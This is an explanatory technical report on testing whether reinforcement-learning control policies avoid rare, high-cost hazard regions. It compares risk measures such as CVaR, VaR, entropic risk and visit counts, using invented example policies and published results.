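# Testing whether a continuous-control policy avoids rare, high-cost regions

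## What does it mean for a policy to avoid a rare, high-cost region?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Continuous control is the part of reinforcement learning in which the program moves a body, such as a legged robot or a car, by issuing real-valued commands many times a second. Researchers usually judge the program by its average total reward over many test runs. A program with a high average can still occasionally bring the body into a situation that causes severe damage, such as a rollover at speed, because one such run in fifty may change the average very little.

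### Basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes a state, which is a complete description of the world at one moment, from an observation, which may leave things out. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. In a board game, the agent picks from a finite list of actions, but in continuous control, an action is a vector of real numbers, such as one torque for each of a robot's motors. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a distribution that depends on the observation.

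An episode, or rollout, is one run from a starting state to termination or a time limit. Its return is the sum of its rewards. Training algorithms often discount this sum, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In this report, "return" means the undiscounted sum unless stated otherwise. The return varies from episode to episode because the starting state, the environment and the policy may each involve chance. The standard objective is the expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ is an episode produced by the policy π and R(τ) is its return. A risk-neutral evaluator judges policies by this number alone, while a risk-averse one gives bad outcomes extra weight.

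*Half Cheetah*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for its Gymnasium library of test tasks, describes a widely used example in which a policy controls a two-dimensional running figure with nine body parts. The policy receives 17 numbers describing the figure's height, angles and velocities, and sets six torques, each between −1 and 1, at the thighs, shins and feet. Each action lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode lasts 1,000 actions, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. It has no term for danger, and the episode continues to its time limit even if the figure lands on its back.

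MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) simulates the physics. Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and open-sourced it in May 2022. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software, it has versions that run many simulations in parallel on graphics processors, so collecting test episodes takes less time than it would on a real robot.

Transitions in the standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, according to *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025). The same action in the same state always has the same result, and only the starting state is random. For the cheetah, this means a small random shift in its initial positions and velocities. A deterministic policy that starts twice from the same state runs the same episode twice, so experimenters who want rare accidents usually have to add them. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol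 Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) subtracted 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step on which the cheetah exceeded a set speed, to represent the robot breaking.

### Reward, cost and the hazard region

Subtracting harm from the reward, as in that experiment, lets a policy offset accidents with speed. The alternative is to measure harm separately as a cost, a non-negative number summed over the episode. The task is then to find the highest return among policies whose cost stays within a budget. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach and defines risk by both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm. Even with a separate cost, an average can hide rare, severe harm. A policy that incurs a cost of 500 in one episode out of fifty and none in the others has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies any budget on the mean above 10. The paper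 therefore limits CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average cost over the worst share of episodes, whereas a risk-neutral formulation would limit the mean.

The hazard region is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, in which a large cost or penalty can occur. It can be defined by speed or posture as well as by location. In the experiments of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, it was a range of speeds for the cheetah and a range of body angles for two other simulated walkers. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), which modifies the cheetah and two other MuJoCo tasks, defines it by the body's position along the x-axis. The cheetah's default observation omits its horizontal position, so a policy can respond to a boundary based on position only if the experimenter adds that position to the observation.

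### Why a good average can lead through danger

The actions that earn the most reward are often close to the dangerous ones. A car that has to be fast, for example, does best near the limit of what it can do without rolling over. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), a study of off-road driving in simulation and with a small real car, describes the returns in such tasks as forming a large cluster of high returns from normal drives and a small cluster of low returns from failures. Failures are rare enough that they have little effect on the mean return.

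In a toy example from Armengol Urpí and colleagues, a car starts from rest and has to reach a goal 2.5 units away. It loses 10 points per step, gains 370 at the goal, and has a 0.2 probability of a 25-point penalty on every step above the speed limit. A risk-neutral algorithm produced a policy that accelerated as hard as possible and arrived in 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit. A risk-averse algorithm produced one that stayed below the limit and took 33 steps. The fast policy saves nine steps, worth 90 points, and loses an average of 13 × 0.2 × 25 = 65 points in penalties, so it should come out ahead by 25 points. The measured gap was a little wider, with mean returns of 79.8 for the fast policy and 48.0 for the slow one. In the worst tenth of episodes, however, the fast policy averaged 15.6 and the slow one still averaged 48.0, because it never risked a penalty. Risk-neutral training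 still worked as intended when it produced the fast policy, since it aims only for the highest mean return.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) builds the same conflict into a maze, with four discrete moves instead of continuous actions. The short way to the target crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a payment that averages 32 points. Crossing therefore loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. Each step loses one point, so the short way has the better mean if it saves more than about six steps. But the payment follows an exponential distribution, whose long tail means that roughly one crossing in 37 loses more than 64 points, so the long way is better for anyone who cares about the worst episodes.

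A region can add risk without changing the mean return. In one of the modified tasks in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), each step inside the region adds a random reward with mean zero. Entering the region makes the return less predictable, but risk-neutral training doesn't penalize this because it optimizes only the mean.

### Three policies

In an invented example, every episode lasts 50 steps, and one region of the state space carries a possible penalty of 500.

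- Policy A takes a short route that spends 10 steps in the region in every episode. It earns 100, less the penalty of 500 in 2% of episodes.
- Policy B makes a detour, never enters the region, and always earns 85.
- Policy C also earns 100 and normally stays out. In 2% of episodes it strays into the region for 10 steps, and whenever it does so it pays the 500.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
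|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Average return in the worst 2% of episodes | −400 | 85 | −400 |
| Episodes that enter the region (entry rate) | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Time steps spent in the region (visit rate) | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Mean return minus the worst-2% average | 490 | 0 | 490 |

A risk-neutral judge prefers A and C to B as long as the penalty occurs in fewer than 3% of episodes, because 100 − 0.03 × 500 = 85. At the given rate of 2%, the penalty would have to reach 750 for B to be equally good.

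### Two kinds of rarity

Policies A and C both get a return of 100 with probability 0.98 and −400 with probability 0.02, so no statistic computed from returns alone can distinguish them. But the chance of a penalty in an episode is the chance of entering the region times the chance of a penalty after entry, and the two policies differ in both. A enters the region in every episode and is penalized in 2% of them (1 × 0.02), while C enters in only 2% of episodes but is penalized every time it does (0.02 × 1).

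Policies A and C need different repairs. A needs another route, or an incentive to take one, while C already has a safe route and needs steadier control. Different changes also lower their means. If the region becomes more dangerous, so that 10% of A's crossings end in a penalty, A's mean falls to 50, while C's stays at 90 because every entry by C already incurred a penalty. If a gusty wind instead doubles the number of times C strays, C's mean falls to 80, while A's doesn't change because A already crosses the region every time. A tester can catch A in the region in a single episode, but C enters it in only about one episode in fifty.

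The speeding car belongs with A because its fast policy exceeds the limit in every episode. Whether its fines are rare depends on whether rarity is measured per step or per episode. Each step above the limit has a 20% chance of a fine, but the chance of at least one over 13 such steps is 1 − 0.8^13, or about 94%, so episodes without a fine are rare. The rollovers in the *RACER* simulations belong with C because a trained driver is seldom upside down, and being upside down always ends the episode with zero reward.

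Whether the numbers can reflect this difference depends on how the designer defines the cost. If the cost records only harm done, A and C again look identical, each with a cost of 500 in 2% of episodes. If the cost is one unit for every step in the region, A accumulates 10 in every episode, while C accumulates 10 in only 2% of episodes.

### Chance, ignorance and accidents in training

Even someone who knew that policy A's true penalty rate was 2%, as in the example, could not predict which episodes would bring the penalty. A tester rarely knows the exact rate. After two penalties in 100 test episodes, the true rate might be 1% or 4%, and at 4% A's mean is 80, so B is better even on average. More testing reduces uncertainty about the rate, but it does not help predict which episodes will bring the penalty.

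Stachowicz and Levine use the terms in their usual sense, with "aleatoric" for irreducible chance in the environment and "epistemic" for lack of knowledge about it. Their method estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, each of which predicts the whole distribution of future returns. In one simulated drive that ended in a rollover, only one of the networks assigned probability to the coming failure while the mean prediction was still high. Greenberg and colleagues instead use "epistemic" for variation due to the environment's conditions and "aleatoric" for variation due to the agent's own actions, so a comparison of the two papers has to rely on what each term describes.

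Accidents during training differ from accidents by the finished policy. Stachowicz and Levine counted every failure while the policy was learning and measured the final policy's speed separately. Over 250,000 training steps on flat simulated ground, a standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) rolled the car 287 times on average, and its final policy drove at 5.87 metres per second. Their algorithm rolled it 69 times and reached 6.81. On a real car, one-tenth the size of a full vehicle, the standard algorithm had four failures and theirs had two. These counts matter to anyone who has to repair the car, but they are weak evidence about how often the finished policy will crash, because they include the accidents of all the policies that training replaced, many of them early and clumsy.

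A policy's training record can make it look either less safe or safer than it will be in use. Policies commonly add random noise to their actions during training to explore, so a car that learns to drive along the edge of a drop will sometimes go over it just because of the noise. The same route may be safe with the noise switched off. Conversely, a policy restricted to low speeds throughout training can complete it without crashing, then crash once its designers lift the limit. A claim that a policy avoids a region therefore has to rest on tests of that policy with its parameters frozen and its actions chosen as they will be in use.

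### Three things a tester may want to know

Three quantities describe how well a policy avoids a rare, high-cost region: how bad the worst episodes are, how often the policy enters the region, and how much worse the bad episodes are than one would expect from the mean. The example shows why measuring one of them is not enough to infer the others.

A and C have the same worst return, although A enters the region fifty times as often. Entry rates, however, don't measure the damage. If the penalty were 5 instead of 500, A would still enter in every episode, but its worst return would be a harmless 95. Even an entry rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a policy avoids the region. In MuJoCo tasks where the body can move both forward and backward, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* reports policies that scored well while wandering near the starting point. Such a policy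 may stay out of a distant region without any tendency to avoid it.

The gap between the mean and the worst episodes is zero for policy B, but it would also be zero for a policy that crashed every time and earned −400. A small gap is evidence that the average is typical of the episodes, but it doesn't show whether the typical episode is good.

Papers differ in which of these measures they report. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* reports mean return and the rate of visits to the region, which are not enough to work out how bad the remaining visits were. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* reports mean return and the average of the worst fifth of episodes, which are not enough to tell a policy like A from one like C. For their toy car, Armengol Urpí and colleagues reported the mean, the average of the worst tenth and the number of steps above the speed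 limit, which together show both the fast policy's behavior and its effect on return.

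## Which number describes a policy's worst returns?

Several numbers can summarize a policy's bad outcomes. One is the average return in the worst tenth of episodes, which separated the fast toy car from the slow one. Others are the variance, the Gini deviation, value at risk, entropic risk and the lowest return in a batch of N episodes. These measures give different rankings of two invented policies: A, which earns 100 in 98% of episodes and −400 in the rest, and B, which always earns 85. Every figure for A also applies to C. Another invented policy, D, earns 85 like B, plus a bonus of 500 in 2% of episodes, so it never does worse than B.

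| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Standard deviation | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Gini deviation | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| VaR at 0.1 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | −100 | 85 | 85 |
| CVaR at 0.02 | −400 | 85 | 85 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.001 | 87 | 85 | 93 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.01 | −37 | 85 | 87 |
| Expected minimum of 10 episodes | 8.5 | 85 | 85 |
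| Expected minimum of 100 episodes | −334 | 85 | 85 |

### Variance and Gini deviation

The variance is the mean squared distance of the return from its own mean, V[R] = E[(R − E[R])²]. Policy A's episodes lie either 10 above the mean of 90 or 490 below it, so its variance is 0.98 × 10² + 0.02 × 490² = 4,900. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 70. Policy D's episodes lie either 10 below its mean of 95 or 490 above it. Squaring removes the sign, so D has the same variance as A. Ranking policies by mean minus standard deviation gives B a score of 85 and D a score of 25. D scores lower only because its bonus raises its standard deviation.

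One remedy is to use the semi-variance, which squares only the shortfalls. It is 4,802 for A and 98 for D. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes it among nine measures of variability, which describe how widely returns spread but not how good they are. Adding 1,000 to every return leaves all nine unchanged, so they are of little use without the mean.

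Penalizing variance can also make the ranking of policies depend on the units of reward. Suppose a tester scores policies by the mean minus 0.002 times the variance. A then scores 80.2 and B scores 85. If the designer divides every reward by 10, the means fall tenfold but the variance falls a hundredfold, so A now scores higher, 8.9 to 8.5, although neither policy's behavior has changed. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, make this objection and propose the Gini deviation instead. It is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent episodes, ½E|R₁ − R₂|. Two episodes of policy A have different returns with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, and those returns differ by 500, so the Gini deviation is ½ × 0.0392 × 500 = 9.8. To estimate it, a tester can collect two sets of n episodes, average the absolute difference over all n² pairs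 and halve the result.

The Gini deviation scales in proportion to the reward, but it is also the same for A and D. The paper states that the variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but this inequality (Glasser's) holds for the standard deviation. The mean minus the Gini deviation equals the average return of the worse of two episodes, which is 80.2 for policy A.

Some training methods limit the variance of the reward at single steps as a stand-in for the variance of the return. The same paper illustrates the difference with a maze in which one route has only fixed rewards, so its return never varies. The per-step variance on this route is 10 when the reward at the goal is 10, and about 36.4 when it is 20. The route is equally safe in both cases, so per-step variance is not a reliable measure of how much the return varies.

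### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at tail mass α is a quantile, the lowest return x for which P(R ≤ x) is at least α. For policy A, VaR at α = 0.1 is 100, because only 2% of episodes are penalized and the cutoff for the worst tenth falls among the ordinary ones. It would still be 100 if the penalty were five million. At an α of 0.02 or less, VaR drops to −400. A tester can therefore use VaR to check whether bad episodes occur at or above a chosen rate, but not to measure how bad the returns below VaR are.

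CVaR averages the quantiles up to that edge:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(R) du

When α is at least 0.02, the worst fraction α of policy A's episodes contains all the penalized episodes, and the rest are ordinary. The integral is then [0.02 × (−400) + (α − 0.02) × 100] / α, which simplifies to 100 − 10/α. This gives 90 at α = 1, 0 at 0.1, −100 at 0.05 and −400 at 0.02, where it stays for any smaller α. Policy A has a higher CVaR than B only if 10/α is below 15, so α has to exceed about 0.67. For example, A ranks above B when we average the worst 70% of episodes, but below B when we average the worst 60%.

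Many papers use a simpler definition, the mean return of the episodes at or below VaR, which can give the wrong value when many episodes have the same return. Greenberg and colleagues write it as E[R | R ≤ VaR]. At α = 0.1 every episode of policy A is at or below VaR, so the formula gives 90. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, use a strict inequality, which would leave only the penalized episodes and give −400. They restrict that version to continuous distributions, for which all these definitions agree. For discrete returns they give another formula, the largest value over ν of ν − E[(ν − R)⁺]/α, where (ν − R)⁺ is the shortfall below ν, or zero if there is none. For policy A the maximum is at ν = 100 and equals 100 − (0.02 × 500)/0.1 = 0, which matches the integral. Ties are likely whenever a task gives a fixed reward for success or a fixed penalty for a crash.

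The estimate from test data is easy to compute. Sort the N returns from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ ≤ R₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ R₍N₎, and let k be αN rounded down. Then

estimated CVaR = [R₍₁₎ + … + R₍k₎ + (αN − k) R₍k+1₎] / (αN)

If αN is a whole number, this is the average of the k lowest returns. With 100 episodes of policy A that happen to include two penalties, the worst ten contain two returns of −400 and eight of 100, and their average is 0. With 25 episodes and one penalty, αN is 2.5, so the estimate is (−400 + 100 + 0.5 × 100)/2.5 = −100. This estimate is so far from the true value because one penalty in 25 episodes is a rate of 4%. A smaller α leaves fewer episodes in the tail, so the estimate needs more episodes in total. For costs, where high is bad, the same procedure starts from the highest value. Some papers give the confidence level, 1 − α, instead of α, so their "CVaR at 0.95" may describe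 the worst 5%.

CVaR depends only on returns in the tail. Policy A's CVaR at 0.02 would be −400 even if its ordinary episodes earned 10,000 each. CVaR also averages within the tail, which can hide how severe the worst cases are. A policy that earns 0 in 10% of episodes and 100 in the rest has the same mean as A and the same CVaR at 0.1, but it never loses 400. At α = 0.02, its CVaR is 0 and A's is −400. A curve of CVaR against α is therefore more informative than a single point. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* plots such a curve for a simulated trading task, from α = 0.1 to α = 1, using 10,000 test episodes.

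### Entropic risk

Entropic risk uses every episode but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. It is defined as −(1/b) log E[exp(−bR)], with b > 0 for risk aversion. (Papers differ on the sign, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* uses β = −b.) For policy A with b = 0.001, the expectation is 0.98 × e^(−0.1) + 0.02 × e^(0.4) ≈ 0.917, which gives an entropic risk of about 87, slightly better than B. With b = 0.01, the expectation is 0.98 × e^(−1) + 0.02 × e^4 ≈ 1.452, which gives about −37, far worse than B. The ranking changes at b ≈ 0.0016.

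For small b, entropic risk is close to the mean minus b/2 times the variance. For policy A, this approximation is nearly right at b = 0.001, where it gives 87.6, but at b = 0.01 it gives 65.5, which is more than 100 points off. Entropic risk therefore isn't just a variance penalty when losses are rare and large. It also penalizes bad surprises more than good ones, so policy D scores higher than B at both settings. As b grows, entropic risk approaches the worst possible return, and for policy A it is about −361 at b = 0.1.

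Entropic risk is hard to use for reporting because the effect of b depends on the scale of the returns. An α of 0.1 means the worst tenth of episodes in any task, but a b of 0.01 can be mild in a task with returns around 10 and extreme in one with returns around 10,000. A published value is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the range of the returns.

### The lowest return among N episodes

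The number of episodes acts as a parameter of the minimum return. A batch of N episodes of policy A contains at least one penalty with probability 1 − 0.98^N, which is 18% for 10 episodes, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The minimum is −400 if the batch contains a penalty and 100 otherwise, so its expected value falls from 8.5 with 10 episodes to −334 with 100. A laboratory that runs more episodes will therefore tend to report a worse minimum for the same policy, and minimums from different numbers of episodes aren't comparable.

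A single observed minimum also doesn't show how often such an episode occurs. If losses have no upper limit, as with the exponentially distributed payment in the guarded maze, the minimum keeps falling as testing continues. It is still worth reporting next to N, because someone can then look at what happened in the episode that produced it.

### Weighted averages of quantiles

Many of these numbers are spectral risk measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, ∫₀¹ VaR_u(R) φ(u) du, whose weights φ(u) are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from worse quantiles to better ones. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of quantiles, and zero on the rest, gives CVaR. Mean-CVaR mixes the two, which keeps some weight on the episodes that CVaR leaves out.

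*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* lists several smoother choices. One is the dual-power weighting, φ(u) = N(1 − u)^(N−1). When N is a whole number, the measure equals the expected lowest return of N independent episodes, because φ is the probability density of the lowest of N independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. With N = 2, the measure is the mean return minus the Gini deviation.

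For policy A, a spectral measure equals 100 − 500w, where w is the total weight it places on the worst 2% of quantiles. The mean has w = 0.02, CVaR at 0.1 has w = 0.2, and the expected minimum of ten episodes has w = 0.18. Choosing a measure in this family therefore means deciding how heavily to weight a rare accident relative to its probability. Policy B is better whenever w is above 0.03, which is 1.5 times the weight the mean gives to accidents.

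### The coherence axioms

Financial mathematicians have a standard list of conditions for a sensible risk measure, which Artzner and colleagues set out in 1999. In terms of returns, where high is good, a coherent measure satisfies four of them:

- **Monotonicity.** A policy that does at least as well in all circumstances doesn't get a lower score. Mean minus standard deviation fails this when it ranks D below B.
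- **Translation.** Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score. Measures of variability fail by design, because a constant has no effect on spread.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every reward doubles the score. Variance and entropic risk fail. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on an entropic ranking as multiplying b by ten, so a change of units can reverse the order of A and B.
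- **Superadditivity.** The score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores. (Finance papers usually state this for losses, as subadditivity.) VaR fails.

VaR's failure matters for tests that examine a task in parts. Suppose an episode has two independent stages, and each stage loses 500 in 6% of episodes. VaR at 0.1 is 0 for each stage, so both pass. But 1 − 0.94² = 11.6% of episodes contain at least one loss, so VaR for the whole episode is −500. CVaR at 0.1 is −300 for each stage and about −518 for the whole episode, which is no worse than the two stages' sum of −600. CVaR and the other spectral measures satisfy all four conditions.

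Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a tiny change in a distribution can move a broad class of coherent measures by any amount if the added outcomes are extreme enough. VaR hardly moves as long as the added share is smaller than α. If one episode in a thousand of policy A returned −100,000, for example, VaR at 0.1 would still be 100, while CVaR at 0.1 would fall from 0 to about −1,000. Outliers may be what a tester is looking for when the harm is rare and severe, even though statisticians often want estimates that resist them. But one glitch in the simulator can also dominate CVaR, so the tester has to replay the worst episodes before trusting the figure.

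### Risk of the whole episode or risk at every step

All the figures above describe the total return of an episode, an approach that *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls *static* risk. Many training algorithms instead apply the risk measure at every step to the return still to come, and choose the action that scores best. This is *iterated* risk, and it can lead to a different policy even if the measure and α are the same.

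Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give an example with two steps. At each step the agent either accepts a certain loss of 5 or takes a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The measure is CVaR at 0.1. A static judge compares complete plans:

- Gambling twice gives 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth averages (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79.
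- Gambling once gives 95 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR is −15.
- Taking the certain loss twice gives −10.

Gambling twice is clearly best. An iterated judge starts with the final step, where the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the certain option scores −5, and picks the certain loss. At the opening step, with that choice fixed, gambling scores −15 and the certain loss scores −10, so the agent takes the certain loss again. It ends up with −10 in every episode, although a plan was available whose worst tenth averages 79. The iterated calculation goes wrong because it considers a bad draw at each step separately, while two bad draws in the same episode happen only once in a hundred episodes. (A table in the paper prints 7.9 for the best plan, but its appendix has the correct 79.)

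Zhou and colleagues argue that this problem affects risk-sensitive algorithms in general. According to their theorem, iterated updates are guaranteed to find the policy with the best whole-episode risk only if the risk measure is the mean or a rescaled and shifted version of it. Their algorithm, Trajectory Q-Learning, instead predicts the return of the entire episode, including rewards already received, and lets the policy depend on the history.

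One test of Trajectory Q-Learning used a small grid where each move subtracts 2 points, some cells give a guaranteed 20, and others give 100 with probability 0.75. An algorithm using iterated CVaR settled on the guaranteed cells, and its returns were always negative. Trajectory Q-Learning found a route through the uncertain cells with a much higher CVaR of the total return. A second test added random, action-dependent penalties to a version of Mountain Car, a continuous-control task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Trajectory Q-Learning did much better than the iterated method when the penalties were large, but the difference shrank when they were small.

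The counterexample is convincing because anyone can check its arithmetic. The experiments cover only two simple tasks, and the theory assumes that an action always leads to the same next state, so only the rewards are random. The theorem also rules out too much. The worst possible return can be worked out step by step without conflict, and so can the entropic risk of an undiscounted return, for which *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* gives an exact recursion. The recursion works because exp(−bR) turns a sum of rewards into a product, so the rewards already received become a common factor that doesn't affect the next choice. Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case can be broken down into step-by-step measures of the same class.

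Under static risk, a plan that was best at the start can look wrong halfway through. In a problem from Gagne and Dayan, the first move leads to a payoff of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a second decision with probability 0.1. There, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 otherwise. At the start, CVaR at 0.1 is 0.7 for the plan that includes the gamble and 0 for the plan that doesn't. At the second decision, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so the certain 0 is better. An agent that recalculates at that point abandons the plan it preferred at the start.

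Avoiding such reversals is called time consistency. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) defines it as the requirement that if one outcome is less risky than another in every possible situation at the next stage, it also counts as less risky now. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) notes that the common practice of reapplying a static measure to the remaining costs can violate this requirement. One solution is to commit to the original plan. In the example, this means judging the second decision by its mean (α = 1), because every possible outcome there already belongs to the worst tenth as seen from the start.

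Another solution is *nested* risk, also called dynamic risk, which applies the measure to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything after it: ρ(r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + …))). It is time-consistent, but it can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their problem so that a chain of unlucky events can lead to a loss of 5, with probability 0.001 from the second decision and therefore 0.0001 from the start. Nested CVaR at 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so it treats the loss of 5 as certain when evaluating the first move, and the agent chooses a certain loss of 4 instead.

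The three approaches also produce different behaviour. In a grid from the same paper, the right-hand exit gives a reward of 3, the left-hand exit a penalty of 2, and falling off the bottom a penalty of 15. Moves sometimes slip downward, and moves to the right slip twice as often as the others. At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads for the right-hand exit from every cell, even in the bottom row. The agent that recalculates starts towards the right-hand exit but turns back once it has slipped, and the nested agent abandons that exit immediately.

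Test results from *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* support the same conclusion. In its trading task, a policy trained on static CVaR and one trained on iterated CVaR had similar average returns over the worst fifth of episodes, but the static one had a higher mean return over all episodes. Because the two algorithms also differed in other ways, the paper compared two versions of one algorithm that differed only in how they applied an exponential weighting, and the iterated version was again more conservative.

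Static CVaR is the natural choice for a tester because it can be computed directly from completed episodes. Nested risk would require many restarts from intermediate states, or a model of the environment, to find the worst tenth of outcomes at each step. However, static CVaR depends on where episodes begin. The policy with the best static CVaR may need to track the reward collected so far, and after bad luck it may take risks that it would avoid at the start. Test episodes that begin halfway through, without that history, can therefore misrepresent how the policy behaves in a full run.

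### Predicted tails and realized totals

Risk-sensitive algorithms often contain a critic, a neural network that predicts the return from the current state and action onward. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that return, usually as a list of quantiles, so an experimenter can calculate a CVaR from it without running test episodes. This predicted CVaR is useful in training, but it is a different quantity from the CVaR of episode totals.

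A critic predicts only future rewards, and its prediction is normally discounted. To compare that prediction with the return of a whole episode, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* converts the predicted return G into s + cG, where s is the discounted reward so far and c = γ^t is the accumulated discount at step t. The result is still a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 500 at step 300 reduces the discounted return by only about 25, so even a perfectly accurate prediction at the start of an episode can give a severe accident very little weight.

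The critic may also have too few quantiles to estimate CVaR accurately. A critic with ten quantiles typically places them at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Policy A's true CVaR at 0.1 is 0, but all ten of its quantiles are 100, so the predicted CVaR is 100 even if each quantile is exactly right. With 25 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.02 and equals −400, but it represents 4% of episodes, so the predicted CVaR is −100.

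Real critics introduce further errors. They learn largely from their own predictions for later states, so a mistake can spread backward through the episode. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower prediction, deliberately shifting the estimate down to correct for overestimation. The policy also learns to choose actions with high predicted returns, and some of those predictions are high only by mistake.

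*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* shows how large the errors can become in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. When networks were trained to predict the exponential of the return, the predicted values shrank almost to zero in risk-averse settings and were orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network in risk-seeking settings. Predicting the logarithm and stabilizing the updates brought the estimates close to the ordinary ones, as they should be in a task with deterministic transitions. A tester who has only the critic's output can't tell whether its estimates are too low, too high or about right, but can check by running the frozen policy and adding up the rewards.

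## How should visits to the hazard region be counted?

Policies A and C have identical returns, although A crosses the hazard region in every episode and C almost never enters it. Counting visits distinguishes them, but different ways of counting can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### Eight measures

Suppose a tester runs N episodes, and episode i lasts Tᵢ steps. Let hᵢₜ be 1 if the body is in the hazard region at step t and 0 otherwise. Let cᵢₜ be the cost at that step, Cᵢ the total cost of episode i, and d the budget.

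| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit rate | Σᵢ Σₜ hᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ | What share of its time does the policy spend in the region? |
| Entry rate | episodes with any hᵢₜ = 1, divided by N | How likely is an episode to enter at all? |
| Separate entries | steps where hᵢₜ = 1 and hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ = 0 | How often does the policy cross into the region? |
| Time to first entry | smallest t with hᵢₜ = 1 | How long does the policy stay out? |
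| Dwell time | length of an unbroken run of steps with hᵢₜ = 1 | Once inside, how long does it remain? |
| Share over budget | episodes with Cᵢ > d, divided by N | How often does an episode exceed the allowance? |
| Mean excess | (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, Cᵢ − d) | How far beyond the allowance does the average episode go? |
| Largest single-step violation | largest cᵢₜ over all i and t | How bad was the worst moment? |

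An episode that starts inside the region counts as entering it at the first step. If an episode never enters the region, its time to first entry is known only to be longer than Tᵢ.

For the three invented policies, assume that each step in the region has a cost of one unit, the budget is 5 units, and each 10-step stay is uninterrupted.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit rate | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
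| Entry rate | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Separate entries per episode | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean dwell time | 10 steps | none | 10 steps |
| Share over budget | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Mean excess | 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Largest single-step violation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalties per entry | 0.02 | none | 1 |

The time to first entry depends on the layout. If A's route reaches the region at step 15, A first enters at step 15 in every episode. C has no median time to first entry, because 98% of its episodes never enter the region.

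Visits alone don't show whether A or C is worse. A enters fifty times as often, but both lose an average of 10 per episode because C's entries are fifty times as likely to end in a penalty. If only 1% of A's entries ended in a penalty, A would lose an average of 5 per episode and C would still lose 10, even though both would visit as often as before.

### How often over budget, and by how much

Mean excess combines frequency and size:

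mean excess = P(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d]

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report the second factor by itself and call it the violation magnitude. For policy C, the magnitude is 5 but the mean excess is 0.1, so readers need to know which of the two a paper reports.

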